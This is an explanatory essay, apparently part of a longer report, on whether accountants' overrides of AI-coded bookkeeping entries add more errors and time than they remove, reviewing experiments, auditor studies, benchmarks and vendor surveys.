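The best-known argument for overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought highly of formulas. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed 20 studies comparing people's forecasts with those of statistical rules, and the rules did better, according to a summary by Dietvorst and colleagues. But Meehl also imagined a highly accurate formula for predicting whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. He argued that someone who learns the professor has just broken his leg should disregard the formula.

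The reviewer's private knowledge that the $12,000 policy covers the owner's own house is a broken leg in this sense. Such facts are rare but strong evidence. Suppose the owner says "this one was personal" about 10 of the 200 incorrect entries and, by mistake, about 1 of the 9,800 correct ones. The message is then about 490 times as common among incorrect entries as among correct ones, and a reviewer who changes all 11 entries removes ten errors and adds one.

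The odd account name, by contrast, was 12 times as common among errors and still led to four wrong overrides for every correction. The owner's message and the odd name can both feel like special knowledge to the reviewer. Banning all overrides would stop her from acting on the message, but letting her act on anything unusual would let in hundreds of mistakes. The broken-leg argument therefore supports overrides based on a fact that she can name and someone else can check, but not those based on a general feeling that this client is different.

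People also override a prediction because they care about something it doesn't measure. Lee and colleagues mention judges in Virginia who were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. In bookkeeping, accountants might change an output to suit the client's reporting preferences, and such a change is an error only if it breaks the accounting policy.

### What people do when they are allowed to intervene

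Businesses have a practical reason to let people change automated outputs. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova measured how much this freedom raises people's willingness to use an algorithm and how it affects accuracy.

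The 292 participants, mostly university students in Zurich, predicted the percentiles American high-school students had achieved in a national mathematics test. They based each prediction on a profile of nine facts about the student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and chose the recommendations so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles. A difference in accuracy therefore could not explain any preference for one source.

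Each participant made predictions for 20 profiles in four blocks and chose a source of recommendations before each block. Researchers randomly assigned 108 people to a "delegation" group, where the chosen source's recommendation automatically became their answer. The other 184 were in a "human-in-the-loop" group and could submit the recommendation or change it freely. The computer 40% of the time gave people in this group the source they hadn't chosen, so that the researchers could check whether people were better at adjusting advice from a source they preferred, but they found no good evidence of that. Participants didn't learn the true results along the way. Each could earn a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs, depending on the accuracy of one randomly selected prediction.

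| | Delegation | Human in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | about 73% |
| Average error of submitted predictions | 17.4 percentiles | 18.0 percentiles |
| Confidence in own predictions (out of 100) | 41 | 48 |

The chance to intervene made the algorithm more popular and the participants more confident, but their predictions became slightly less accurate. The loss was 0.6 percentiles, about 3% of the average error, and was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Sele and Chugunova attribute it to the adjustments, because the recommendations were practically the same in both groups. Within the second group, however, the predictions that people had adjusted were not significantly less accurate than those they had left alone.

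Participants changed the recommendation 63% of the time, even though it was already filled in and accepting it took no effort. The average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged answers as zero. But they chose poorly which recommendations to change. The researchers classed the worst quarter, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they did adjust a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if its error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller.

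In signal detection terms, these participants' separation between good and bad outputs was about zero, or slightly below. A lower threshold for making changes can't help such a reviewer, because she is no more likely to change a bad output than a good one. One likely reason is that a recommendation was far off when a student was unusual in a way the profile didn't show, so nothing on the screen gave the participant cause for doubt. Participants had no information beyond what the model had. An accountant is in a better position if she has the invoice in front of her, but not if she checks a code against the bank line alone.

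Participants also received no feedback, and presumably few of them knew much about American schools. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might have made better adjustments, but say they might also have relied less on the recommendations.

The experiment does not establish why people adjusted outputs so often. At work, a reviewer may feel pressure to show that she has done the review. An approved entry looks the same whether or not she read it, while a changed entry is evidence of effort. If her manager takes a long list of changes as a sign of care, or a client asks what he is paying for, she has a reason to act on weaker doubts, but doing so would not make her any better at spotting errors. Sele and Chugunova did not test this motive, so its effect on bookkeepers is an inference.

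### Correcting a detail and spoiling the answer

Sometimes a person changes an input to an automated decision and leaves the system to calculate the result. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied this with models that first identify features a person can understand, called concepts, and then derive an answer from them. A model for recognising birds, for example, might first identify wing colour and beak shape. A user who disagrees about a feature can move a slider, and the model recalculates its answer.

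In earlier tests, automatically replacing wrong features with the true values had improved the models' answers. Furby and colleagues let people change the features themselves. In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten images. In the other, 104 people played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model's advice, and half of the players had sliders for changing the features. Some players had a model that named the best move about 99% of the time, and others had one that did so 81% of the time.

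The changes did not improve the accuracy of people's final decisions by a statistically significant amount in either study. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, a negligible difference in so small a group. Overall, the changes made the models' own answers less accurate for the skin model and the better blackjack model, but more accurate for the poorer blackjack model. The last section described the same pattern in lie detection, where people's adjustments hurt the better detector.

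In most cases people had made the features more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighted the features differently from people, so an accurate correction to a feature could still make the answer worse. Something similar could happen in accounting. Suppose a reviewer corrects a supplier's name from "Northgate" to "Northgate Leasing", and the software has a rule that codes all payments to Northgate Leasing as Equipment Rental. If this payment was for repairs and the software had coded it correctly under the old name, correcting the name makes the entry wrong.

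People made many of the changes for reasons other than correction, often to see how the model would react. The researchers counted a change as a correction if the user moved a slider only once and set it close to "present" or "absent". By that measure, 45 of the doctors' 93 changes and 160 of the blackjack players' 243 were not corrections. The doctors put the slider back near its starting point in only 11 cases, and the players in only 60. That did no harm in an experiment, but in accounting software a change made out of curiosity stays in the books until someone reverses it.

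### Slips

A reviewer can also judge an entry correctly and then do something she did not intend. Psychologists call this a slip. She might pick the account listed above the one she wanted, edit the wrong row, or include one payment too many in a bulk change.

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) incidentally recorded some slips while checking an automated overseer, a set of rules for deciding when a supervisor should step in because an AI agent had asked a needless question. A human annotator judged 60 of the same episodes without seeing the overseer's verdicts, pressing "y" to intervene and "n" to leave the agent alone. In three cases, the annotator pressed "n" by mistake when they meant "y".

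Three slips in 60 verdicts noticeably lowered the measured agreement between the annotator and the overseer. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.791 with the slips and 0.921 after the researchers corrected them. One annotator's three mistakes are too few to give a general rate, and people who recode transactions do more than press one of two keys. But anyone who saw only the first figure would have overestimated how much the annotator disagreed with the overseer.

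Records of overrides carry the same risk. If a reviewer accidentally changes a correct entry she meant to approve, the log shows a wrong override, and her manager may conclude that she distrusts the software. In the main example, slips on half a percent of the 9,800 correct entries would produce 49 wrong overrides, half the total of 98. Teaching her when to trust the software would not prevent those 49. A slip while she is correcting a real error replaces one wrong code with another, which lowers *d* and leaves *f* unchanged.

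### When less doubt means more missed errors

A manager who finds many wrong overrides may decide to train reviewers to trust the software more. In the threshold table, training that raises a reviewer's threshold from 2.33 to 2.80 cuts her wrong overrides from 98 to 25, but it also raises the number of machine errors she leaves in the books from 80 to 117. The total number of errors falls, but their total cost rises if a missed error costs more than about twice as much as an introduced one.

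Automation bias could raise the threshold further. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. Sele and Chugunova found a mild form of the same bias. When their participants adjusted a recommendation, they moved it about 0.9 percentiles less if it came from the algorithm than if it came from a person, although the recommendations were almost identical.

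Training can avoid this trade-off only if it increases the separation, by teaching reviewers which doubts are usually mistaken. A bookkeeper who learns how prepayments work will stop recoding annual insurance premiums to Insurance Expense, and will be more likely to notice when the software wrongly codes one there. If her manager tells her only that the software is right 98% of the time, she may leave the software's wrong entries alone along with its correct ones.

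## What has been measured among accountants?

No published study appears to report how often accountants replace correct automated entries with wrong ones. Firms can't calculate this rate from their own records either, because they normally treat the accountant's final entry as correct. Researchers have measured related effects, including how AI changes accountants' working time and how much weight auditors give to an algorithm's estimate.

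### When the accountant's entry counts as the truth

A firm might log the code its software suggested and the code the accountant finally kept. If the firm treats the accountant's code as correct, it counts every override as a machine error and every approval as a correct output. The wrong-override rate is then zero by definition and the correction rate is 100%, however carelessly the accountant works.

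In the example with 10,000 transactions, the software makes 200 errors and the reviewer changes 218 entries, 98 of them wrongly. The log would show 218 machine errors and none remaining after review, when 178 errors actually remain. The machine error rate in the log, 2.18%, is close to the true 2% only because the 98 wrong overrides recorded as machine errors roughly offset the 80 machine errors absent from the log.

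The log becomes more misleading when the software improves. If the software's true error rate falls to 0.5%, the same reviewer changes about 130 entries, and the logged error rate is 1.3%. The software now makes a quarter as many errors as before, but the logged rate has fallen by only about 40%. A manager who reads the log would think the reviewer had corrected 130 errors, when she had corrected 30 and introduced about 100.

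The record is even harder to interpret when software learns from its users. The post *Learning from Accountants* says that PredictAP retrains its invoice-coding models every day on customers' corrections, and warns that a system that learns too quickly may overfit to outliers, such as cases where the human was wrong. If the software learns a wrong code from an override and the accountant approves that code the next month, the log records a correct output, so agreement between them can rise without either becoming more accurate.

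### Ways to find wrong overrides

One way to find wrong overrides is blind recoding. An expert who had no part in the original work uses the invoices and the firm's accounting policy to code a sample of transactions. She doesn't see the codes that the software and the reviewer assigned, because she might agree with them too readily.

In *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an AI system classified software defects by type of failure and by origin. The author and senior technical managers reviewed 71 of these classifications together and confirmed 91% of the failure types and 88% of the origins. Some of these reviewers had helped to produce the classifications, so the study relies mainly on a second check, in which a senior manager with no earlier involvement classified 55 defects blind. This manager's answers matched the original failure type in 85% of cases and the origin in 80%. Agreement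 was lower in the blind check, as one would expect, but with so few defects, the gap could be due to chance.

An expert's own mistakes matter more when she checks the entries the reviewer left unchanged than when she checks the ones the reviewer changed. Suppose she miscodes 3% of transactions. If she recoded all 218 changed entries, she would misjudge about seven, and the firm would still have a good estimate of the number of wrong overrides. The other 9,782 entries include only 80 errors, and she would wrongly dispute about 291 of the correct ones, so nearly four in five of her disagreements with the books would be her own mistakes. A second expert would have to settle those disagreements before the firm could estimate *d*. A firm can therefore measure *f* with less effort than *d*, provided it has kept the software's original outputs.

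A firm can also mix test items, entries whose correct codes it already knows, into a reviewer's ordinary work. Test items shown with wrong codes measure *d*, and those shown with correct codes measure *f*. A firm that plants only errors won't learn whether its reviewers change correct codes to wrong ones.

Estimating *f* this way takes many test entries because wrong overrides are rare. If a reviewer wrongly changes five of 500 correct test entries, the best estimate of *f* is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The break-even *f* of 1.22% from the main example lies inside that range, so the test can't show whether her review helps. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 percentage points on either side would take about 9,500 correct test entries. Recoding the entries she has actually changed takes less work as a way to estimate *f*.

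A firm can also look for later reversals, where someone restores the software's original code at the month-end close, at year-end or during an audit. This takes almost no work if the firm keeps a history of each entry, but the firm will find only the wrong overrides that somebody notices. If colleagues reverse 30 of the 98 wrong overrides in the example, the firm would put *f* at about 0.3%, less than a third of its true value. Colleagues are also more likely to notice a large misplaced payment than a small one, and some of their reversals may be mistakes.

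### Accountants who use AI

The largest body of data on accountants who check AI's work comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. A company that sells accounting software supplied the transactions. According to *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, their early description of the project, the software classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts.

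The survey sample does not represent accountants in general. Nine of the 277 respondents worked for the partner company and almost all the others used its software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. Choi and Xie surveyed them in November 2024 and March 2025. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it, so any comparison between these two groups rests on a few dozen people. The survey also found that 62% of respondents worried about errors in AI-generated reporting, but this does not show how many errors there were.

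Choi and Xie then built a simplified theoretical model of how accountants use AI, and its predictions fitted the survey. The model helps to explain the survey answers but adds little independent evidence, because Choi and Xie based it on those answers.

They reported large differences between accountants who used AI and those who did not:

| Measure | Difference for AI users |
|---|---|
| Clients supported each week | 55% more |
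| Billable hours | 21% more |
| Share of time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less, for extensive users |
| Time to close the month's books | 7.5 days less |
| Number of accounts in use in the ledger | 12% more |

The figure for billable hours comes from PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* The reduction in data entry is about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and the accountants who saved this time spent more time on clients and quality assurance.

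Closing the books means finishing a month's records so that the business can report on that month. In the sample this took an average of 21.6 days. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* reports a 35% reduction, to 14.1 days. A firm might close sooner because the software codes transactions faster or because its accountants check less, and the number of days doesn't show which.

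The 12% increase measures detail, which Choi and Xie call ledger granularity. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of a firm that stops recording everything under payroll and separates bonuses, benefits and meals. Such detail makes reports more useful if the codes are right. But counting accounts doesn't measure accuracy, since a meal recorded under Bonuses adds as much detail as one recorded under Meals. The measure even rises when a reviewer wrongly moves a payment to a previously unused account.

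### Who intervened, and when

Senior accountants stepped in more often than junior staff when the software's confidence dropped. Experience also affects which work accountants give to the software. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* quotes the paper's estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in experience goes with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which need more judgement.

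The experienced accountants' choice to intervene at low scores makes sense if the scores are well calibrated, because a reviewer can spoil more correct outputs there and still reduce the total number of errors. Among outputs with a score of 60%, 40% are wrong, so a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors reduces the total as long as she spoils less than 40% of the correct outputs. Among outputs with a score of 99%, she would have to spoil less than about 0.6%.

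Choi and Xie were concerned mainly about too little intervention. MIT Sloan quotes their observation that accountants still tend to follow the AI's suggestions when it suggests diverging categories for an uncertain transaction, which raises the risk of wrong acceptances. But CFO Dive quotes them as writing that less experienced accountants may "under-utilize the AI's suggestions". An accountant who ignores a correct suggestion and enters a different code makes a wrong override if her code is wrong. "May" is appropriate because Choi and Xie would have needed the correct code for each transaction to tell whether an accountant who intervened was right.

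### Separating the effect of AI from the choice to use it

Accountants who use AI may differ from those who don't in other ways. A well-run firm might adopt new software early and also close its books quickly, and an accountant with many simple clients might find AI especially useful. Either would produce differences like those in the table even if the software had no effect.

Choi and Xie had some protection against this because firms started using the software at different times. A researcher can compare changes at firms that start using it with changes over the same period at firms that have not yet started, which removes lasting differences between firms. But a firm may adopt the software in the same month that it hires a better finance manager. Choi and Xie acknowledge in the trial's registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), that the firms in their data chose to use AI.

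The first version of that registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (Choi and Xie, 2024), described the whole project as a randomised controlled trial. In the April 2025 version, the main evidence comes from the partner company's data, supplemented by a "framed field experiment", in which people from the relevant profession do realistic tasks knowing they are in a study. Choi and Xie planned to recruit about 300 accountants to categorise transactions and reconcile accounts, some with AI. The registration lists 50 accountants with AI, 50 without it and 200 who would answer a survey, so the random comparison would involve about 100 people.

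*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* quotes a passage about a pilot in which participants randomly assigned AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those who worked without it. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the field data, because random assignment removes the accountants' choice of whether to use AI.

The pilot doesn't show whether the accountants improved on the software's output. Suppose that accountants working alone get 85% of codes right, accountants with AI get 92% right, and the AI alone would get 95% right. The AI would have made the accountants more accurate, but their changes to its output would have introduced more errors than they fixed. An experiment could detect this by also scoring the software's unreviewed outputs, and by counting changes to correct outputs separately from changes to incorrect ones.

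The experiment has no published results on how many errors or how much time accountants added by changing high-confidence classifications. The registry entry, last updated in April 2025, lists the trial as "in development" and has no results. Its primary outcomes include reporting quality, working hours and job satisfaction, but not wrong overrides. Choi and Xie say the experiment should help them understand errors and how people interact with the software, and the planned sample could yield a useful estimate. If 50 accountants each reviewed 100 outputs, 95 of them correct, there would be 4,750 chances for a wrong override. With an *f* of 1%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, or somewhat less accurate if the accountants differed greatly.

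### Auditors and evidence from an AI system

Experiments on auditors provide better evidence of cause and effect, though they concern a different decision. An auditor often judges an estimate by a client's management, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans. Her firm may produce its own estimate and find the client's too favourable. She then decides how large an adjustment to propose. A small adjustment means she gave little weight to her firm's evidence and favoured the client's estimate.

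*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence contradicting a client's figures came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the participants were 170 senior staff from the Big 4 accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. Each led the audit of an imaginary bank whose earnings were $28 million too high, according to the audit firm's evidence.

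The disagreement was about the value of the property that secured the bank's loans. The audit firm had used three indices of property prices. In one version of the case, the bank's management had used a structured method with detailed market data, but only the two most favourable indices. In the other version, management had relied on the judgement of its loan officers and credit analysts. The researchers also varied whether the audit firm's evidence came from human specialists or from an AI system called Amadeus, but kept the evidence the same.

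| Average adjustment proposed | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Management relied on staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Management used structured market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When management relied on staff judgement, the source of the audit firm's evidence made no significant difference. When management used market data, auditors who received the AI system's evidence proposed 40% of the possible $28 million adjustment, compared with 71% for those who received the same evidence from human specialists. Doubts about whether the firm approved of the system don't seem to explain the gap. Auditors' average agreement that their firm viewed the source as credible was 5.61 out of 7 for the AI system and 5.92 for the specialists, a difference that was not statistically significant.

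The researchers also asked the auditors to rate the quality of management's evidence. A structured method raised these ratings whether the audit firm had used an AI system or a human specialist. But higher ratings led to smaller adjustments only among auditors who had evidence from the AI system. This suggests that both groups judged management's evidence in the same way, but gave it more weight when it contradicted an AI system than when it contradicted a person. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) suggest that auditors may use the source as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence.

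The evidence that the effect depends on management's method is weaker. The earlier version excluded 29 participants who wrongly answered questions about the source or method described in their case. With all 199 participants included, the interaction between source and method was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.16), even though the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm a predicted effect. Only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it every week may react differently.

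The case had no known correct value, so the study did not measure wrong overrides. The auditors also chose between two estimates that other people or systems had produced, whereas a bookkeeper usually compares the software's code with her own idea of the right one. If she reacts similarly, she may be most likely to override a correct code when she has a respectable-looking alternative, such as the code the firm used last year.

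Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, tested whether believing that an algorithm can learn affects how much people rely on it. They gave 100 auditors a case in which a company had recorded a $13.2 million loss on a patent, and an algorithm's estimate implied a further loss of $10.5 million. Some read that the algorithm adapted to new data, and others that it used fixed rules. The outlook for natural gas prices, which affected the patent's value, was either fairly certain or very uncertain. When it was very uncertain, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.6 million with the learning algorithm and $5.0 million with the fixed one. When it was fairly certain, the average was higher with the fixed algorithm, but the difference was not significant.

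The statistical support for the $1.6 million difference is modest, with a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.06 after the researchers excluded 22 auditors who spent more than 15 minutes on a single screen. They then found the same pattern among 145 online recruits with business degrees. A news item from Gies College of Business (2025) reports that the study has since been published.

The online experiment also shows why reliance is a poor measure of accuracy. Each participant estimated the patent's value, saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured reliance as the "weight of advice", which is the distance a participant moved towards the algorithm's estimate divided by the distance between the two original estimates. Someone who started at $10 million, saw $8 million and settled on $9 million had a weight of 0.5. But the algorithm's estimate was always 20%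 below the participant's first estimate. It contained no information about the patent, so following it was neither right nor wrong.

Two further studies suggest that the setting affects how much people rely on AI. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) examined how giving an AI system some input affects auditors' reliance on it. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026), the effect depended on whether auditors had an external locus of control, a tendency to attribute events to outside forces rather than their own actions. In *On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026), people facing a financial reporting dilemma followed a language model's advice when it came with an explanation. Without one, they seemed to discount the advice and sometimes reacted against it.

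Huang and colleagues conclude that a firm should aim for neither blanket acceptance of a model's advice nor blanket resistance to it. They point out that a compulsory checkpoint might stop accountants from deferring too much to the model but might also lead them to reject sound advice. They propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing the model's, and acknowledge that a mistaken first estimate can influence the final one. They have not tested whether this procedure improves accountants' judgement.

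### How many errors do reviewers find?

Older research on spreadsheets provides some evidence on the correction rate. In Raymond Panko's spreadsheet inspections, reviewers found 54 of 97 errors, or about 56%, which is close to the 60% in the examples above. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 65%.

Reviewers must find an error before they can correct it, so 56% would be an upper limit on *d* in that setting. Formula errors may also be easier or harder to find than wrong account codes. With a *d* of 56% and software that gets 2% of entries wrong, the break-even *f* is about 1.1%. Panko's count does not help to estimate *f*, because it covers the errors reviewers found and not the correct cells they might have changed.

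A better test would mix correct and incorrect records and ask for the corrected values. *FinMaster* (2025), a set of financial tasks for testing language models, has part of this design. In one auditing task, the model must list each inconsistent transaction, the wrong fields and its best estimate of the right values. If accountants did the same task with enough correct records included, researchers could calculate both *d* and *f*.

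### How often AI makes accounting errors

The case against frequent overrides depends on the software usually being right. Recent tests suggest that some AI systems are wrong often enough to justify frequent intervention.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tests language models on accounting for assets such as Bitcoin. A program compared the models' 4,248 attempts with reference entries. In 2,328 attempts (55%), the model posted at least one line to an account that the reference entry did not use. It entered a wrong amount in only 198 (about 5%). In most of the attempts with a misposted account, the model's entry had the same number of lines as the reference, so the model had usually substituted one account for another. Such an entry can look complete and still balance, so a reviewer has to understand the transaction to find the error.

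These results probably overstate the error rate on routine bookkeeping. Accounting for crypto-assets is specialised work, and some of the accounts the program marked as wrong may have been defensible. The models also attempted every task, whereas a commercial product can hold back entries it has low confidence in.

Language models have also had trouble with ordinary business transactions. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that Digits tested 19 language models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. No general-purpose model classified more than 70% of them correctly. Digits' own system did better, partly because it could not suggest accounts that a client did not have. The general-purpose models also often lacked context. For example, the correct account for a payment to Uber might depend on which card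 or account the money came from.

The businesses in the test had between 15 and 281 categories each, with a median of 66. The more categories a business has, the more similar ones there are for the software or a reviewer to confuse. Digits reports that American accountants reviewed all the transactions and their expected categories. Unless they categorised the transactions without seeing the original categories, the test may have counted some mistakes in the original books as correct answers. Digits also has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent repetition of the test would be stronger evidence.

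*Point, Don't Fix* (Fox, 2026) gives a less reliable figure. Fox, chief technology officer of Arvo Tech, writes that an unnamed finance chief tested several leading models and that the best, Claude Opus 4.7, successfully completed 80% of accounting tasks. He compares this to an accountant who makes a mistake on 20% of decisions, but a task can contain many decisions. If a model gets each entry wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only 82% of ten-entry tasks without a mistake.

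The table shows how much these differences matter to a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors. The Xero figures again depend on the company's claim of about 96% accuracy being true.

| Outputs under review | Share counted as wrong | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Xero's automatically reconciled lines | about 4% | 2.5% |
| Best general-purpose model in Digits' test | at least 30% | at least 26% |
| Attempts in *Crypto Accounting Bench* | 55% | 73% |

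A reviewer of the crypto entries could wrongly change nearly three-quarters of the correct ones and still leave fewer errors than she found. For Xero's reconciled lines, the limit is only one in 40 of the correct lines. An accountant who moves from checking a general-purpose chatbot's work to checking lines that accounting software has selected for high confidence should therefore change far fewer. To decide how much its reviewers should intervene, a firm needs the error rate for the entries they see rather than headlines about AI's accuracy.

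### Which parts of the claim rest on measurement?

The claim that accountants' interventions add errors is an inference. Commerford and colleagues found that auditors tended to give an AI system's evidence less weight than a person's, in a hypothetical case with no known right answer. Panko measured how many spreadsheet errors reviewers found. Neither measured *f*, and without it nobody can say whether accountants as a group make good software's output worse. They would if *f* were above the break-even rate, which can be as low as 1% or 2% for accurate software.

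The claim that interventions add time is partly true by definition, because changing an entry takes time and changing a correct entry cannot make it more accurate. How much time they add is unknown. Choi and Xie compared time use between accountants who use AI and accountants who don't, so their figures do not show how long accountants spend changing correct entries, or how much sooner the books would close if they left those entries alone.

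## What does a wrong override cost in time and later errors?

A wrong override takes the reviewer time to make, and a colleague may later have to work out why the accounts look odd and reverse the change. Until then, the wrong code can cause more errors in later months' accounts and in the software's suggestions.

### Four uses of time

The reviewer spends time inspecting each entry, investigating the ones she doubts by opening an invoice or asking the client, and changing some of them. Someone may later have to spend more time fixing the changes that were wrong.

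Suppose the reviewer of the 10,000 transactions spends 20 seconds inspecting each entry, or 55.6 hours in total. With an *f* of 1%, she changes 218 entries. If each change takes three minutes, including any investigation, the changes add 10.9 hours. The 98 wrong overrides account for 4.9 of those hours, or about 7% of her 66.5-hour total.

She probably also checks some correct entries and then leaves them unchanged. In an earlier example, the account names on 490 correct entries looked odd to her. If she wrongly changes 98 of these entries and spends two minutes checking each of the other 392 before accepting it, these checks take 13.1 hours. That is more time than she spends on all her changes, and a log of overrides would not include it.

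Wrong overrides can take longer to reverse than to make. The reviewer spends 4.9 hours making the 98 wrong overrides. If colleagues notice 30 of them and need 20 minutes to trace and reverse each one, they spend ten hours correcting less than a third of the errors.

| Activity | Entries | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting every entry | 10,000 | 20 seconds | 55.6 hours |
| Investigating correct entries and leaving them alone | 392 | 2 minutes | 13.1 hours |
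| Correcting machine errors | 120 | 3 minutes | 6.0 hours |
| Making wrong overrides | 98 | 3 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| Repairing the wrong overrides that someone notices | 30 | 20 minutes | 10.0 hours |

All the times in the table are assumptions. Researchers have timed warehouse packers who depart from automated instructions, but no comparable figures for bookkeepers appear to exist.

Inspection takes the most time, and it takes just as long when the software makes fewer mistakes. If the machine error rate falls to 0.5%, the reviewer still inspects for 55.6 hours. She spends another 6.5 hours on changes, about 5 of them on wrong overrides.

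Counting only inspection and changes, the accountant in the main example reduces the total by 22 errors, at about three hours per error. If she reviewed only the 1,000 unusual entries, she would remove a net 85 errors in 10.6 hours, or about seven and a half minutes per error.

### Waiting in the queue

Review can also delay entries that nobody changes. Suppose the software codes all 10,000 entries overnight, but none of them reaches the books until the reviewer approves it. If she reviews for six hours a day, she needs about eleven working days, and the average entry waits more than five.

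Each three-minute change delays every entry behind it. If the 98 wrong overrides are spread evenly through the queue, they delay the average entry by about two and a half hours and the last one by 4.9 hours. A business that cannot close its books until every entry is processed must wait the full 4.9 hours.

The delay can build up if the reviewer has little time to spare. Suppose 10,000 entries arrive each month, and she has 64 hours to review them but needs 66.5. She falls about 2.5 hours further behind every month, and after a year about 4,400 entries are waiting. Without the wrong overrides, she would need 61.6 hours and would finish each month's entries on time.

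In QuickBooks, payments wait in the pending list until someone reviews them, so a slow review leaves reports incomplete. Entries that Xero reconciles automatically don't wait for review, but any machine errors among them stay in the books until a reviewer finds them.

It is hard to tell how much review adds to the time businesses take to close their books. FloQast (2026), which sells software for this work, surveyed accounting and finance professionals in the United States and Britain and found that 57% of closes took seven days or more. Organisations at the top of its five-level scale of AI maturity closed in 6.7 days on average, and those at the bottom in 8.7. As with Choi and Xie's comparison of closing times, the organisations that adopt AI may close faster simply because they are better run.

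### What finance staff report

Several software companies have sponsored surveys on how long people spend checking AI's work. In the largest, paid for by the accounting software company Sage, the market research firm IDC surveyed 2,275 senior finance decision-makers in February 2026. *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026) reports that respondents spent an average of about 12.9 hours a week checking output from AI or automated systems, with nearly half reporting 15 hours or more.

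The average is less precise than it looks. Respondents chose a range of hours, and IDC used the midpoint of each range. Permenter and Bindels also acknowledge that some people may have reported their own time and others their whole team's. If three managers each spent four hours checking, one company could have reported four hours and another twelve.

Sage's press release, *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), leaves out this caution and attributes nearly 13 hours a week to "finance professionals". It also puts 63% of respondents in North America, but the numbers in IDC's brief work out to 46%.

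Datarails, which sells financial-planning software, sponsored a survey of 270 chief financial officers and other finance leaders. According to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*, finance teams spent 26% of their working week checking AI output, or about ten hours of a 40-hour week. Among the leaders themselves, 96% spent at least a tenth of their time checking or fixing AI output, and 8% spent more than half.

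The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* adds that Global Surveyz Research ran the survey in July at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $100 million in annual revenue. IDC's respondents worked at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees, so the two surveys mostly cover businesses of different sizes.

Other surveys give much lower figures. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes one by Foxit, which sells document software. Executives thought AI saved them 4 hours and 36 minutes a week and said they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes checking its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users reported saving 3 hours and 36 minutes and spending 3 hours and 50 minutes on checks, a net loss of 14 minutes.

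| Sponsor | Respondents | Reported checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | 2,275 senior finance decision-makers | about 12.9 hours a week |
| Datarails | 270 finance leaders | 26% of the team's working week |
| Foxit | Executives | 4 hours 20 minutes a week |
| Foxit | Other users | 3 hours 50 minutes a week |

All these figures rely on people's estimates of their own time. Someone might count checks she would have made anyway, such as reading through a report that a junior colleague used to prepare. The sponsors also sell finance or document software, and some present their products as a way to make checking easier. Sage, for instance, used its results to promote AI that explains its answers.

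None of the surveys can show how much time wrong overrides take, because they don't separate time spent on correct outputs from time spent on incorrect ones. For example, they count an hour spent finding a duplicate payment the same as an hour spent doubting a correct code.

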